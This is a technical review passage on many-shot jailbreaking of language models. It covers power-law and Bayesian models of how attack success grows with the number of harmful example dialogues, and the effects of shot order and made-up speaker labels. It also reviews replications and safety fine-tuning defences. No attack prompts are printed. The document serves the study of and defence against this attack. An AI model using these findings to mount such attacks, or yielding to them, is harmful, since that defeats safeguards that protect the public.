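Both versions of the paper contain another route to a power law. Attention heads usually give some attention to a marker at the start of the text. If this marker gets c times as much attention as one shot, its share of the total after n shots is c/(n + c). If c is 10, the marker takes 91% of the attention after one shot, 50% after 10, 10% after 90 and 1% after 990. At high doses, its share falls in proportion to 1/n. This happens even if every shot is identical and there is nothing to average out. The share c/(n + c)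 equals (1 + n/c)^(-1), which is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c equal to c.

The toy model shows that a power law can arise without anything specific to harmful requests, but it matches the measurements only loosely. It always gives an exponent of 1 for averaged curves, while the measured slopes vary with model size. If averaging explained the misuse results, seven-eighths of the fall in NLL after the first shot would happen by the eighth. But in the experiments, the success rate was still close to zero at 8 shots and kept rising up to 205. The start marker could delay the fall if it attracted a lot of attention, but nobody has shown that this happens in a many-shot jailbreak.

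The assumption of equal attention also looks wrong. If a head averages all the shots, their order cannot matter. But when Dai and Patel rearranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless shots, compliance was highest with the harmful ones closest to the final request. Moving the harmful shots from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B. A more realistic model would give recent shots more weight, which could change the exponent or even the shape of the curve. Anil and colleagues left testing their proposed mechanisms to future work.

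### Replications and newer models

Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments exactly because the code and much of the data are private. A separate part of the Anil team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best other method that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model. This supports the claim that the attack works, but it doesn't test the power law, because the replication measured ASR and not NLL.

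*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* replicates the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, with up to 48 shots. The replication is only partly independent, because one of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, also worked on the original paper, and one of its datasets comes from that paper. Two language models rated the responses. The table shows the share rated inappropriate before any attempt to protect the model, with a range where the two models disagreed.

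| Dataset | 0 shots | 4 shots | Maximum shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 shots) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% (48 shots) |

The shallow slope in the insult results could mislead a reader who saw only the NLL line into thinking that extra shots made little difference. According to the fitted line, NLL per token fell by at most 3% with each doubling of the shots, or no more than about 10% between 4 and 48 shots, yet the share of insulting responses more than doubled over that range.

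The replication's results on formatting differed from the original's. When the attacker had to use made-up speaker labels, the slope flattened on the three sets of harmful requests, and inappropriate responses to them almost disappeared. On the insult questions, the slope did not change and the attack still usually worked. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* suggests that a small model may be bad at working out what unfamiliar labels mean. If so, this protection would weaken as models improve, which would fit the original finding on Claude 2.0.

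A power law that holds up to 48 shots might also fail at higher doses. Kim and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found curves where success falls and later rebounds, which no single power law can describe.

Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that more harmful shots lead to more compliance, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Dai and Patel tested 1,404 harmful requests with 4 to 128 shots. Compliance rose with the share of harmful shots on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but stayed low on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist this attack. Their judge checks only for refusals, so some of the compliance they counted may be of little use to an attacker.

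*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* found rates of only 11% to 12% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots, but it reports its results for smaller models inconsistently. The text describes a steady rise for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, and a peak of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B at 64 shots. However, the main table gives 39.5% and 63.5% as the results for 32 shots. These results show that the two smaller models are vulnerable, but they are a poor basis for fitting a curve.

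The evidence on GPT-5.4, a more capable model, is mixed. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes that developers have hardened frontier models against plain harmful examples. But in the image-and-text experiments of *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, attacks on GPT-5.4 still succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew. Both findings could be true if the hardening mainly covers plain text, or if it lowers the success rate but doesn't stop it from rising with more examples.

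These 2026 results are success rates, so they do not show whether NLL still follows a power law in current models. No public many-shot curve of any kind appears to exist for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

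## Sigmoid curves, saturation and the Bayesian account

Success rates under many-shot jailbreaking often follow a sigmoid curve. They stay near zero at low doses, climb quickly and then level off. A power law in negative log-likelihood (NLL) can reproduce the slow start and the climb, but it doesn't explain where the curve starts or why it might stop short of 100%. The Bayesian account is meant to explain both by treating the model as if it were inferring, from the examples in the prompt, what kind of text it is continuing.

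### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose that the text in a prompt follows one of two patterns. In the safe pattern, the assistant refuses harmful requests, and in the harmful pattern, it complies. Training leaves the model with some odds between the two patterns before it reads any examples, which are the prior odds. An example of compliance is more likely under the harmful pattern, so it raises the odds. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

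new odds = old odds × P(example | harmful pattern) / P(example | safe pattern)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If b is the logarithm of the prior odds and each example adds the same evidence d, then after n examples

log odds = b + d n

The probability of the harmful pattern is the sigmoid function of the log odds:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

For example, if the prior odds of the harmful pattern are 1 to 1,000 and each example is twice as likely under that pattern as under the alternative, the pattern's probability is 3% after 5 examples, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Every example doubles the odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the current probability. The first example adds about 0.1 percentage points, the tenth adds 17, and the twentieth adds about 0.1 again. As in the earlier NLL example, the curve can start flat without a threshold.

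If safety training only lowers the prior odds, it moves this curve to the right without changing its height, as a competitive blocker does in pharmacology.

### Levelling off below 100%

A model can be in the harmful pattern and still not give the harmful answer every time. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law that allows for this. With two patterns, the probability of the harmful answer after n examples is

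P(n) = [ρ_h p_h^(ηn+1) + ρ_s p_s^(ηn+1)] / [ρ_h p_h^(ηn) + ρ_s p_s^(ηn)]

ρ_h and ρ_s are the prior probabilities of the harmful and safe patterns. The probability of the harmful answer is p_h under the harmful pattern and p_s under the safe one. The efficiency η is the number of Bayesian updates one example counts for. Arora and colleagues added it because an example contains many tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

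Each term in the formula is a prior multiplied by the probability of a run of identical examples. The denominator covers the examples already in the prompt, and the numerator covers those plus one more. The law becomes easier to read as a weighted average:

P(n) = w(n) p_h + [1 − w(n)] p_s

Here w(n) is the weight of the harmful pattern, and its log odds are log(ρ_h/ρ_s) + ηn log(p_h/p_s). As n grows, w(n) approaches 1 and P(n) approaches p_h. The plateau is therefore the probability of the harmful answer under the harmful pattern, which can be less than 100%. The NLL floor is −log p_h.

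For instance, if the harmful pattern has a prior of 1%, p_h is 0.4, p_s is 0.001 and η is 0.05, the harmful pattern has half of the weight after about 15 shots and 99% after 30. The harmful answer then has a probability of just under 40%, and further shots hardly raise it.

When Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, p_h was between 0.98 and 1.00 on yes-or-no personality questions but only 0.39 on harmful requests from HarmBench. For the base model, the HarmBench figure was 0.85. On HarmBench, they measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and a model can comply without using it, so the 0.39 does not mean that the Instruct model goes on refusing 61% of such requests. The prompts also had to fit within about 7,000 tokens, so the curve may not have reached the fitted value of 0.39.

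### Predicting the crossover dose

In the simplest Bayesian account, the hundredth example counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They started from the power law for NLL and assumed that the evidence from the n-th example shrinks in proportion to n^(-α), which makes the total evidence from N examples proportional to N^(1-α). If α is 0.5, the total grows with the square root of the number of examples, so examples 5 to 16 together add only as much as the first 4.

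Their Bayesian model also includes activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Researchers record the activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as answers that match a psychopathic persona and answers that don't. They subtract the second set's average from the first's to get a direction. While the language model runs, they add a multiple m of this direction to its activations at one layer. A positive m pushes the language model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

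The full model is

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1-α)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering, b is the log of the prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. Some equations in the paper have a stray minus sign, but the version that makes sense is probability = sigmoid(log odds). Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior. The crossover dose N* is the number of shots at which the log odds reach zero:

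N* = [−(a m + b)/γ]^(1/(1-α))

If a model has no steering (m = 0), b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, its log odds are √N − 6, which is zero at 36 shots. The table compares this model with one that has lower prior odds and one that gets half as much evidence from each shot.

| Model | 0 shots | 9 shots | 36 shots | 81 shots | 256 shots | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −6, γ = 1 | 0.25% | 5% | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% | 36 |
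| b = −8, γ = 1 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% | 64 |
| b = −6, γ = 0.5 | 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 88% | 144 |

Without any shots, the model with b = −8 looks the safest by far, and the other two look identical. At 81 shots, the model with γ = 0.5 is much safer than the other two models. A test at zero shots measures only b, so it can rank models in the wrong order for an attacker with a long context window.

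In the formula, steering changes b. If a is 2, steering the first model with m = 1 raises b to −4 and lowers N* to 16 shots, while m = −1 raises N* to 64. A small error in the estimate of α also causes a large error in the crossover dose N*. With b = −6 and γ = 1, N* is about 20 shots if α is 0.4 but 88 if α is 0.6.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the Bayesian model on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each testing for one persona. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held that morality is an illusion or that life has no meaning. They combined 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, with 33 steering strengths, and sampled 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They then fitted the formula to most of the steering strengths and predicted behaviour at the rest. The table gives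 the correlations between these predictions and the measured behaviour.

| Model | Probability of persona-matching answer | Crossover dose N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B also showed a correlation of 0.98 for behaviour. It adopted the personas after only a few examples, which fits the earlier finding that larger models learn faster from harmful shots.

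The formula also worked on a harmless task, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. This result supplies part of the same-model comparison that Anil and colleagues did not include.

These high correlations support a narrower claim than they seem to. The researchers held out steering strengths rather than long prompts, so to predict N* at one strength they could use complete curves up to 128 shots at neighbouring strengths. This does not show whether N* can be predicted from the first 8 shots, which would be more useful to know for safety testing. Correlation is also a lenient measure here, because any two curves that rise from near 0% to near 100% over a similar range will correlate strongly.

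The formula describes averages over many questions and prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge, and these averages could be smooth even if the model's answer to each question switches abruptly. The persona tests also involve no dangerous requests, since answering "yes" to a psychopathic statement doesn't give anyone instructions for a weapon. Compliance with dangerous requests may level off below 100%, and Bigelow's formula has no constant for such a plateau.

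Steering behaves like a change in the prior only within limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability followed a sigmoid for steering strengths m between −3 and 3 on the three harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the others. With stronger steering, the answers became close to random even after many shots. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, so that steering along one does not affect the others. However, *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed a measure of its belief in anger. A real model probably has many overlapping patterns, and "safe" and "harmful" are convenient labels for two groups of them.

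### Mixed examples and their order

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, from September 2026, applied the Bayesian account to seven models and treated harmless examples as evidence against the harmful pattern. It models the success rate as p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful pattern), the same weighted average that Arora's law uses. The table gives the success rates of text attacks on three of the models, by number of harmful examples.

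| Model | 0 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |

The attacks succeeded fairly often even with no examples, probably because the researchers had also altered the final request adversarially.

For a quantitative test, they used a sigmoid whose log odds depend on the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, their strength and the number of harm categories they cover. They fitted it to some of the measurements and predicted the success rate for combinations they had left out, including different mixes of harmful and harmless examples. The predictions missed by 3.1 percentage points on average. This is a more direct test than a correlation, and it covers two recent commercial models. However, most of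 the measured rates lie between about 15% and 75%, where a sigmoid is close to a straight line, so the test shows little about the curve's flat ends. The paper also doesn't compare the sigmoid with any other formula.

The fitted sigmoid also adds the same log odds for every harmful example, which doesn't match the table very well. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raise the log odds by 1.2, the next four by 0.3 and the last four by 0.5. We would expect this slowdown if later examples carry less evidence, as in Bigelow's model, or if the curve plateaus somewhat above 50%. Measurements up to 12 examples can't distinguish between the two explanations.

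Later examples can carry less evidence partly because they repeat what earlier ones established. In a text attack with eight harmful examples, GPT-5.4 complied 26.2% of the time when all eight came from one harm category and 41.9% when each came from a different category. The paper accounts for this redundancy by subtracting a penalty for every pair of examples. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so a constant penalty per pair would eventually outweigh the evidence, and extra harmful examples would reduce compliance. The correction is therefore plausible for a dozen examples but not for hundreds.

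The order of the examples is a more serious problem for the account. A sum, like the average in Anil's toy model, is the same in any order, so it can't explain why Dai and Patel found that harmful examples raised compliance more when they were near the final request. Harmful examples in the middle of the prompt produced nearly the same compliance as those at the beginning, and spreading them throughout produced more. A Bayesian model could give recent examples more weight, but the weights would be extra constants fitted to the data, not predictions of the theory.

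Dai and Patel also found that models can learn the format of the examples without learning to comply. In one experiment, every answer in the prompt began with the same neutral word. Llama-3.1-8B began 87% of its refusals with that word, while Gemma-4-31B hardly ever did. A single set of odds between a safe and a harmful pattern cannot describe Llama's behaviour, because the model evidently inferred at least two things from the same examples.

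### Comparing the Bayesian law with other formulas

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They began with small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random processes with known rules each generated a fifth of the text, so the true prior for each was one in five. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which is some evidence that the law's constants can be interpreted as intended.

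All four formulas fit whole curves about equally well. The researchers then fitted them to only the first part of each curve and predicted the rest. The table shows the prediction error as a fraction of the average probability, averaged over models of five depths.

| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
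| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law predicted best from very little data, but its lead over the power law had disappeared by the time Arora and colleagues used 10% of the curve. The lead also depended on letting several of the law's probabilities share a value, which reduced the number of constants. Without this simplification, its error at 5% of the curve was 0.182, the worst of all, so the theory alone doesn't account for the good result.

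Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors in fitting whole curves were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Arora and colleagues did not report how well the formulas predict the later part of a curve on real models, which a developer would want to know before relying on a short test.

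All four formulas did worst on HarmBench, the task closest to a real jailbreak. The Bayesian law's error there was between 0.19 and 1.21, compared with at most 0.11 on the personality questions. Part of the gap is probably because the error is divided by the average probability, which is small when a model rarely gives the harmful answer.

Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. That seems right, since formulas with no Bayesian content fit just as well. Other mechanisms could also make harmful answers steadily more likely, including the process resembling fine-tuning that *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes. Arora and colleagues also argue that Anil's toy model of attention cannot be the real mechanism because it yields only a plain power law, but they overlook the part of that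 model in which attention to the start marker gives a bounded power law.

The formulas do disagree near the ceiling, where the harmful answer is almost certain. In Bigelow's model, the NLL is log(1 + e^(−log odds)). Once the log odds are large, this is close to

NLL ≈ e^(−b) × e^(−γ N^(1-α))

This expression falls faster than any power law. The table continues the worked example (b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5) and compares it with a power law that matches it at 36 and 81 shots.

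| Shots | NLL in Bigelow's model | NLL under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 81 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 144 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 |
| 256 | 0.000045 | 0.0011 |

At 256 shots, the NLLs differ by a factor of about 25, but the probabilities of the harmful answer are 99.995% and 99.89%, too close for any practical measurement of ASR to distinguish. Bigelow and colleagues fitted probabilities, so their high correlations are not evidence about which curve is right at high doses. The straight log-log lines that Anil and colleagues found on psychopathy questions favour the power law there, though the two papers tested different models. Those lines also pose a problem for the derivation of Bigelow's formula, which assumes a power law for NLL but produces a curve that violates it.

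The power law and the sigmoid can both hold if evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of shots. Suppose that

log odds = b + β log N

The odds are then proportional to N^β, and near the ceiling the NLL is approximately e^(−b) N^(−β), which is a power law. The probability still follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Each doubling of the number of shots adds the same amount of evidence, whereas in Arora's law each individual shot does. Dai and Patel used nearly this form, with log(N + 1), to analyse their compliance rates. They chose it for convenience and did not test it against alternatives, so the power law and the S-shaped curve are mathematically compatible, but that both hold in practice is not yet an empirical finding.

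Averaging over questions might also explain the straight lines. Even if every question followed Bigelow's formula, the average NLL at high doses would depend mostly on the few most resistant questions and could fall much more slowly than a typical question's NLL.

### Whether enough context always works

If every example adds evidence and the total grows without limit, enough examples will overcome any prior odds. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem of this kind under three assumptions. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good behaviour) and describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component.

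- The ill-behaved component has an initial weight w₀ greater than zero.
- On text that the ill-behaved component produces, each new sentence is on average more likely under that component than under the other. The average log ratio is always greater than some positive d, however long the text becomes.
- The ill-behaved component behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score that never rises above some negative limit.

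Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score to within any chosen margin ε of that limit, or below it. Its length in sentences is

(1/d) × [log(1/w₀) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The length depends on w₀ only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer gives little protection. With d = 2 and ε = 0.1, a weight of one in a million requires about 9 sentences, and a weight of one in a trillion requires about 16.

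Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. A fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length an attack needs by an amount proportional to the prompt's length. Choosing the best of k responses adds only log k to the bracket. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become evidence for good behaviour, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

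To test the theory, they used Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable views and used it in place of the ill-behaved component. Text from this copy shifted the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. They also estimated that d was five times as large for the chat model as for its pre-trained version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

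The theorem is sound, but it does not necessarily apply to every harmful answer, even though a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of text, because the third assumption is much harder to satisfy. A model might adopt the voice of a rude or lawless assistant and still refuse, in that voice, to explain how to make a nerve agent. No component of the model would then behave badly after every prompt on that subject, so the theorem would not guarantee that any prompt works. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Sampling text from the ill-behaved component will usually produce one, but an attacker who already had such a component might be able to use it directly instead of jailbreaking the model.

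The second assumption matters most for the shape of the curve. It requires each example to add at least a minimum amount of evidence, but the experiments suggest that later examples add less. Wolf and colleagues show that their result is compatible with a gradual decline. If the evidence from the n-th example shrinks as n^(-α), the total grows without limit when α is at most 1 and approaches a fixed value when α is greater than 1. The total could also level off if a model gave weight only to the most recent examples, as the results of Dai and Patel might suggest. If b = −6 and the total evidence levelled off at 4 units, the log odds would level off at −2, a success rate of 12%.

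A plateau below 100% therefore has at least two possible causes. Either the harmful pattern has nearly all the weight but the harmful answer is still unlikely under it, as in Arora's law, or more examples have stopped adding evidence while the safe pattern still has most of the weight. Both can produce the same success curve, but a second attack that raises the prior odds should affect them differently. Adding 2 to the log odds would raise the plateau in the example from 12% to 50% if limited evidence is the cause, but would leave it at 12% if p_h is 0.12. Researchers could test this on harmful requests with steering experiments like those of Bigelow and colleagues. The persona curves from those experiments don't distinguish the two causes, because with enough shots they approach 100% at every steering strength at which the model still behaves normally.

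## Whether safety training changes the starting point or the slope

Training can make a model more resistant to many-shot jailbreaking by raising the intercept, so that the harmful answer is less likely to begin with, or by flattening the slope, so that each extra shot helps the attacker less. Under a power law with no floor, NLL = C n^(-α), an attacker needs C^(1/α) shots to bring the harmful answer's NLL down to 1. The table shows what each change does to a made-up model with C = 8 and α = 0.5.

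| Model | C | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Higher intercept | 12 | 0.5 | 144 |
| Half the slope | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

A developer who changed only the intercept would have to raise C from 8 to 64 to get the same protection as halving the slope. That would cut the probability of the harmful answer after one shot from about one in 3,000 to less than one in 10^27.

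A higher intercept is still useful, especially when the slope is already shallow. If α is 0.08, roughly its value for misuse requests in the Claude 2.0 experiments, raising C by only 10% more than triples the number of shots an attack needs. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they worry that an attacker can use the same effect in reverse, combining the shots with another jailbreak to lower the intercept and so reduce the number of shots needed. They conclude that a lasting defence has to flatten the slope or raise the floor K.

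### Training experiments at Anthropic

Anil and colleagues first looked at ordinary training. They measured the NLL of insulting answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning, and the NLL of both insulting and deceptive answers during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, but the slope did not flatten. (One figure caption has the intercept falling, but it describes the same change: harmful behaviour became less likely without shots, which means a higher NLL.)

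Part of the rise in the intercept might have had nothing to do with safety. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on the tokens it already prefers, as a lower sampling temperature would, and this raises the NLL of every unlikely answer. To check, Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's NLLs on the insult questions at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Even the most favourable temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so this effect explains at most a small part of the rise.

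They then trained the model against the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with 1 to 10 question-and-answer shots, which could be harmful or harmless, and followed each prompt with a harmless final answer. They trained on up to about a billion tokens and tested with up to 30 shots. Again the intercept rose while the slope for harmful answers hardly changed. The slope for harmless answers fell to about zero because the trained model readily gave them without any examples. Fine-tuning had therefore made harmless answers the default, but had not stopped the model from learning to give harmful ones from examples in the prompt.

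Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. The reward model penalised compliance. After 200 training steps, the intercept had risen but the slope had not changed. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference.

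Anil and colleagues also saw no significant change in the floor K, but this finding is weaker. The NLLs in the targeted experiments lie roughly between 250 and 330, and over such a narrow range a higher floor looks almost the same as a higher C. If the NLL falls from 290 at 4 shots to 250 at 30, multiplying the whole curve by 1.1 gives 319 and 275, while adding 29 to the floor gives 319 and 279. The difference matters because more shots can overcome the first change but not the second, but measurements up to 30 shots can't establish which one training produced.

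### Lower priors and lost knowledge

In the Bayesian account, training could lower the prior probability of the harmful pattern, or it could change the probabilities of particular answers under that pattern. If only the prior changes, the model retains the ability to behave harmfully and will do so given enough evidence for the pattern.

Arora and colleagues tested this on the small models they had trained on text from five artificial processes. They fine-tuned each model on text from only one process, varying the amount by a factor of 100. Then they put examples from the other four in the prompt to see whether the model would return to those processes. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left most of the model's knowledge of the other processes intact, so the examples brought them back. With more fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and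 knowledge of the others deteriorated too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred output came from the favoured process and the other from one of the remaining four. With a tenth of the data used in the fine-tuning experiments, this changed the model's knowledge of all five processes, including the favoured one. Damage to the favoured process is a known side effect, because the method rewards only a wider gap between the two probabilities, which can occur even when both fall.

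These results depend on the fitted constants, which become less reliable as training gets heavier. The average error of the Bayesian law was 0.028 before post-training, 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after preference optimisation. The power law and the other formulas got worse by similar amounts. Heavy preference training may therefore change the curve in ways that none of these formulas describes well.

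Arora and colleagues then compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct model had lower priors for harmful requests and for three harmful personas, but the harmful pattern still dominated in both models with enough shots. The researchers take this as further evidence that real-world post-training changes only the prior.

The persona results support that conclusion, but the HarmBench results are harder to reconcile with it. A change in the prior alone would not have lowered the fitted probability of the harmful answer under the harmful pattern from 0.85 to 0.39. The Instruct model also learned better from examples than the base model on every task except HarmBench. Post-training may have changed how the model words its compliance rather than how often it complies, but something other than the prior seems to have changed.

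Lowering the prior and raising C both make the harmful answer less likely at the start, but they increase the number of shots an attack needs in different ways. In Arora's law, if each shot doubles the odds of the harmful pattern, cutting the prior odds by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 10 shots, however many the attack needed before. In the power law, raising C multiplies the number of shots. A developer who had measured only the drop in harmful answers at zero shots would therefore get very different forecasts from the two laws.

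*DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two groups of Qwen1.5 models, one of which had learned to comply with harmful requests before its safety training. After safety training, both groups refused about equally often, but when they were trained on new harmful examples, attack success rose faster at first in the group with the earlier exposure. This suggests that models with equal refusal rates can differ in how well they resist harmful examples, though the same difference might not appear when the examples are in a prompt.

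### Flattening the slope

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery got a different result from Anil and colleagues. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing the last request or answering it without an insult. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities. The insult attacks had 8 to 65 shots, and the harmful-request attacks had 8 to 49. Half of all the attacks used the model's standard speaker labels and half used made-up ones.

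Each slope in the table is the change in the logarithm of NLL per token when the number of shots doubles. A negative slope means that extra shots help the attacker.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning, made-up labels | After, made-up labels | After, standard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
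| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

With standard labels, the slope before fine-tuning was −0.013 on insults and steeper than in the first column on all three sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning therefore removed the attacker's advantage from extra shots on three of the datasets and cut it by at least half on set 1. Sets 2 and 3 were not in the training data, so the effect carried over to new requests. On insults with made-up labels, the intercept stayed at 0.37 after fine-tuning, so training changed only the slope there. Anil and colleagues found the reverse.

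The model's responses improved as well. With the longest attacks and standard labels, the share that judges rated inappropriate fell to 1–4% on the three sets of harmful requests and to at most 3% on insults. Without shots, the rates were already low before fine-tuning, so testing only single requests would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Fine-tuning did not make the model overcautious. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the fine-tuned model 200 harmless prompts that looked suspicious and 200 toxic ones. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless prompts than the original model did, and it still refused the toxic ones. It also did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This is some evidence that weakening the attack need not weaken in-context learning, though it comes from one simple task. The main drawback was the style of the model's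 replies. When language-model judges compared the two models' replies in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%.

In another version of the experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attack. They hoped it would learn to distinguish a fake assistant's text from its own. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned the approach because the model might have been learning to behave harmfully.

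Their projection that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 shots is for set 1, where the slope stayed negative, and it assumes that jailbreaks begin when the NLL per token reaches 1.0. Uncertainty in the slope alone would move the estimate between about 240 and 480 shots, but the choice of threshold matters far more. With made-up labels, the original model's NLL was already below 1.0 at 48 shots, yet the judges rated only 1% of its responses inappropriate. If jailbreaks begin only below the NLL measured at that point, the same line predicts that they would start at about 14,000 shots.

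Testing this directly would be better. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000, enough for about 1,000 shots of this length.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as the longest ones they tested, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. A model can learn to ignore ten bad examples without learning to ignore an arbitrary number. If so, the slopes on Llama may stay flat only up to the longest attacks used in training, and the curve could start to fall again soon after 48 shots.

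But length probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the curves from Anthropic's targeted training should be flat up to 10 shots and fall only after that. Anil and colleagues describe no such bend. They report that the whole curve shifted upwards with its slope largely intact, even though their training covered a third of the tested range, or more than half of it on a logarithmic axis.

There is also evidence that training on short attacks can protect against longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied a different attack, which adds an automatically optimised string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. They trained five open models to refuse requests with such strings. Training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every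 experiment.

For a simplified transformer, Fu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that an attack can cause. The bound grows with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the numbers of manipulated examples in the prompt during testing and training. The ratio is 0.55 both for training on 10 shots and testing on 30, and for training on 20 tokens and testing on 120, so by this measure the first is no harder than the second. The comparison is rough, because the bound leaves out constant factors and a token in an optimised string is not equivalent to a shot. Still, the comparison makes it less obvious that a defence trained on 10 shots should fail at 30.

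Ackerman and Panickssery's own explanation is that they included attacks with made-up speaker labels in the training data. They report that without these attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The varied labels may have forced the model to recognise attacks by their content, because the format kept changing.

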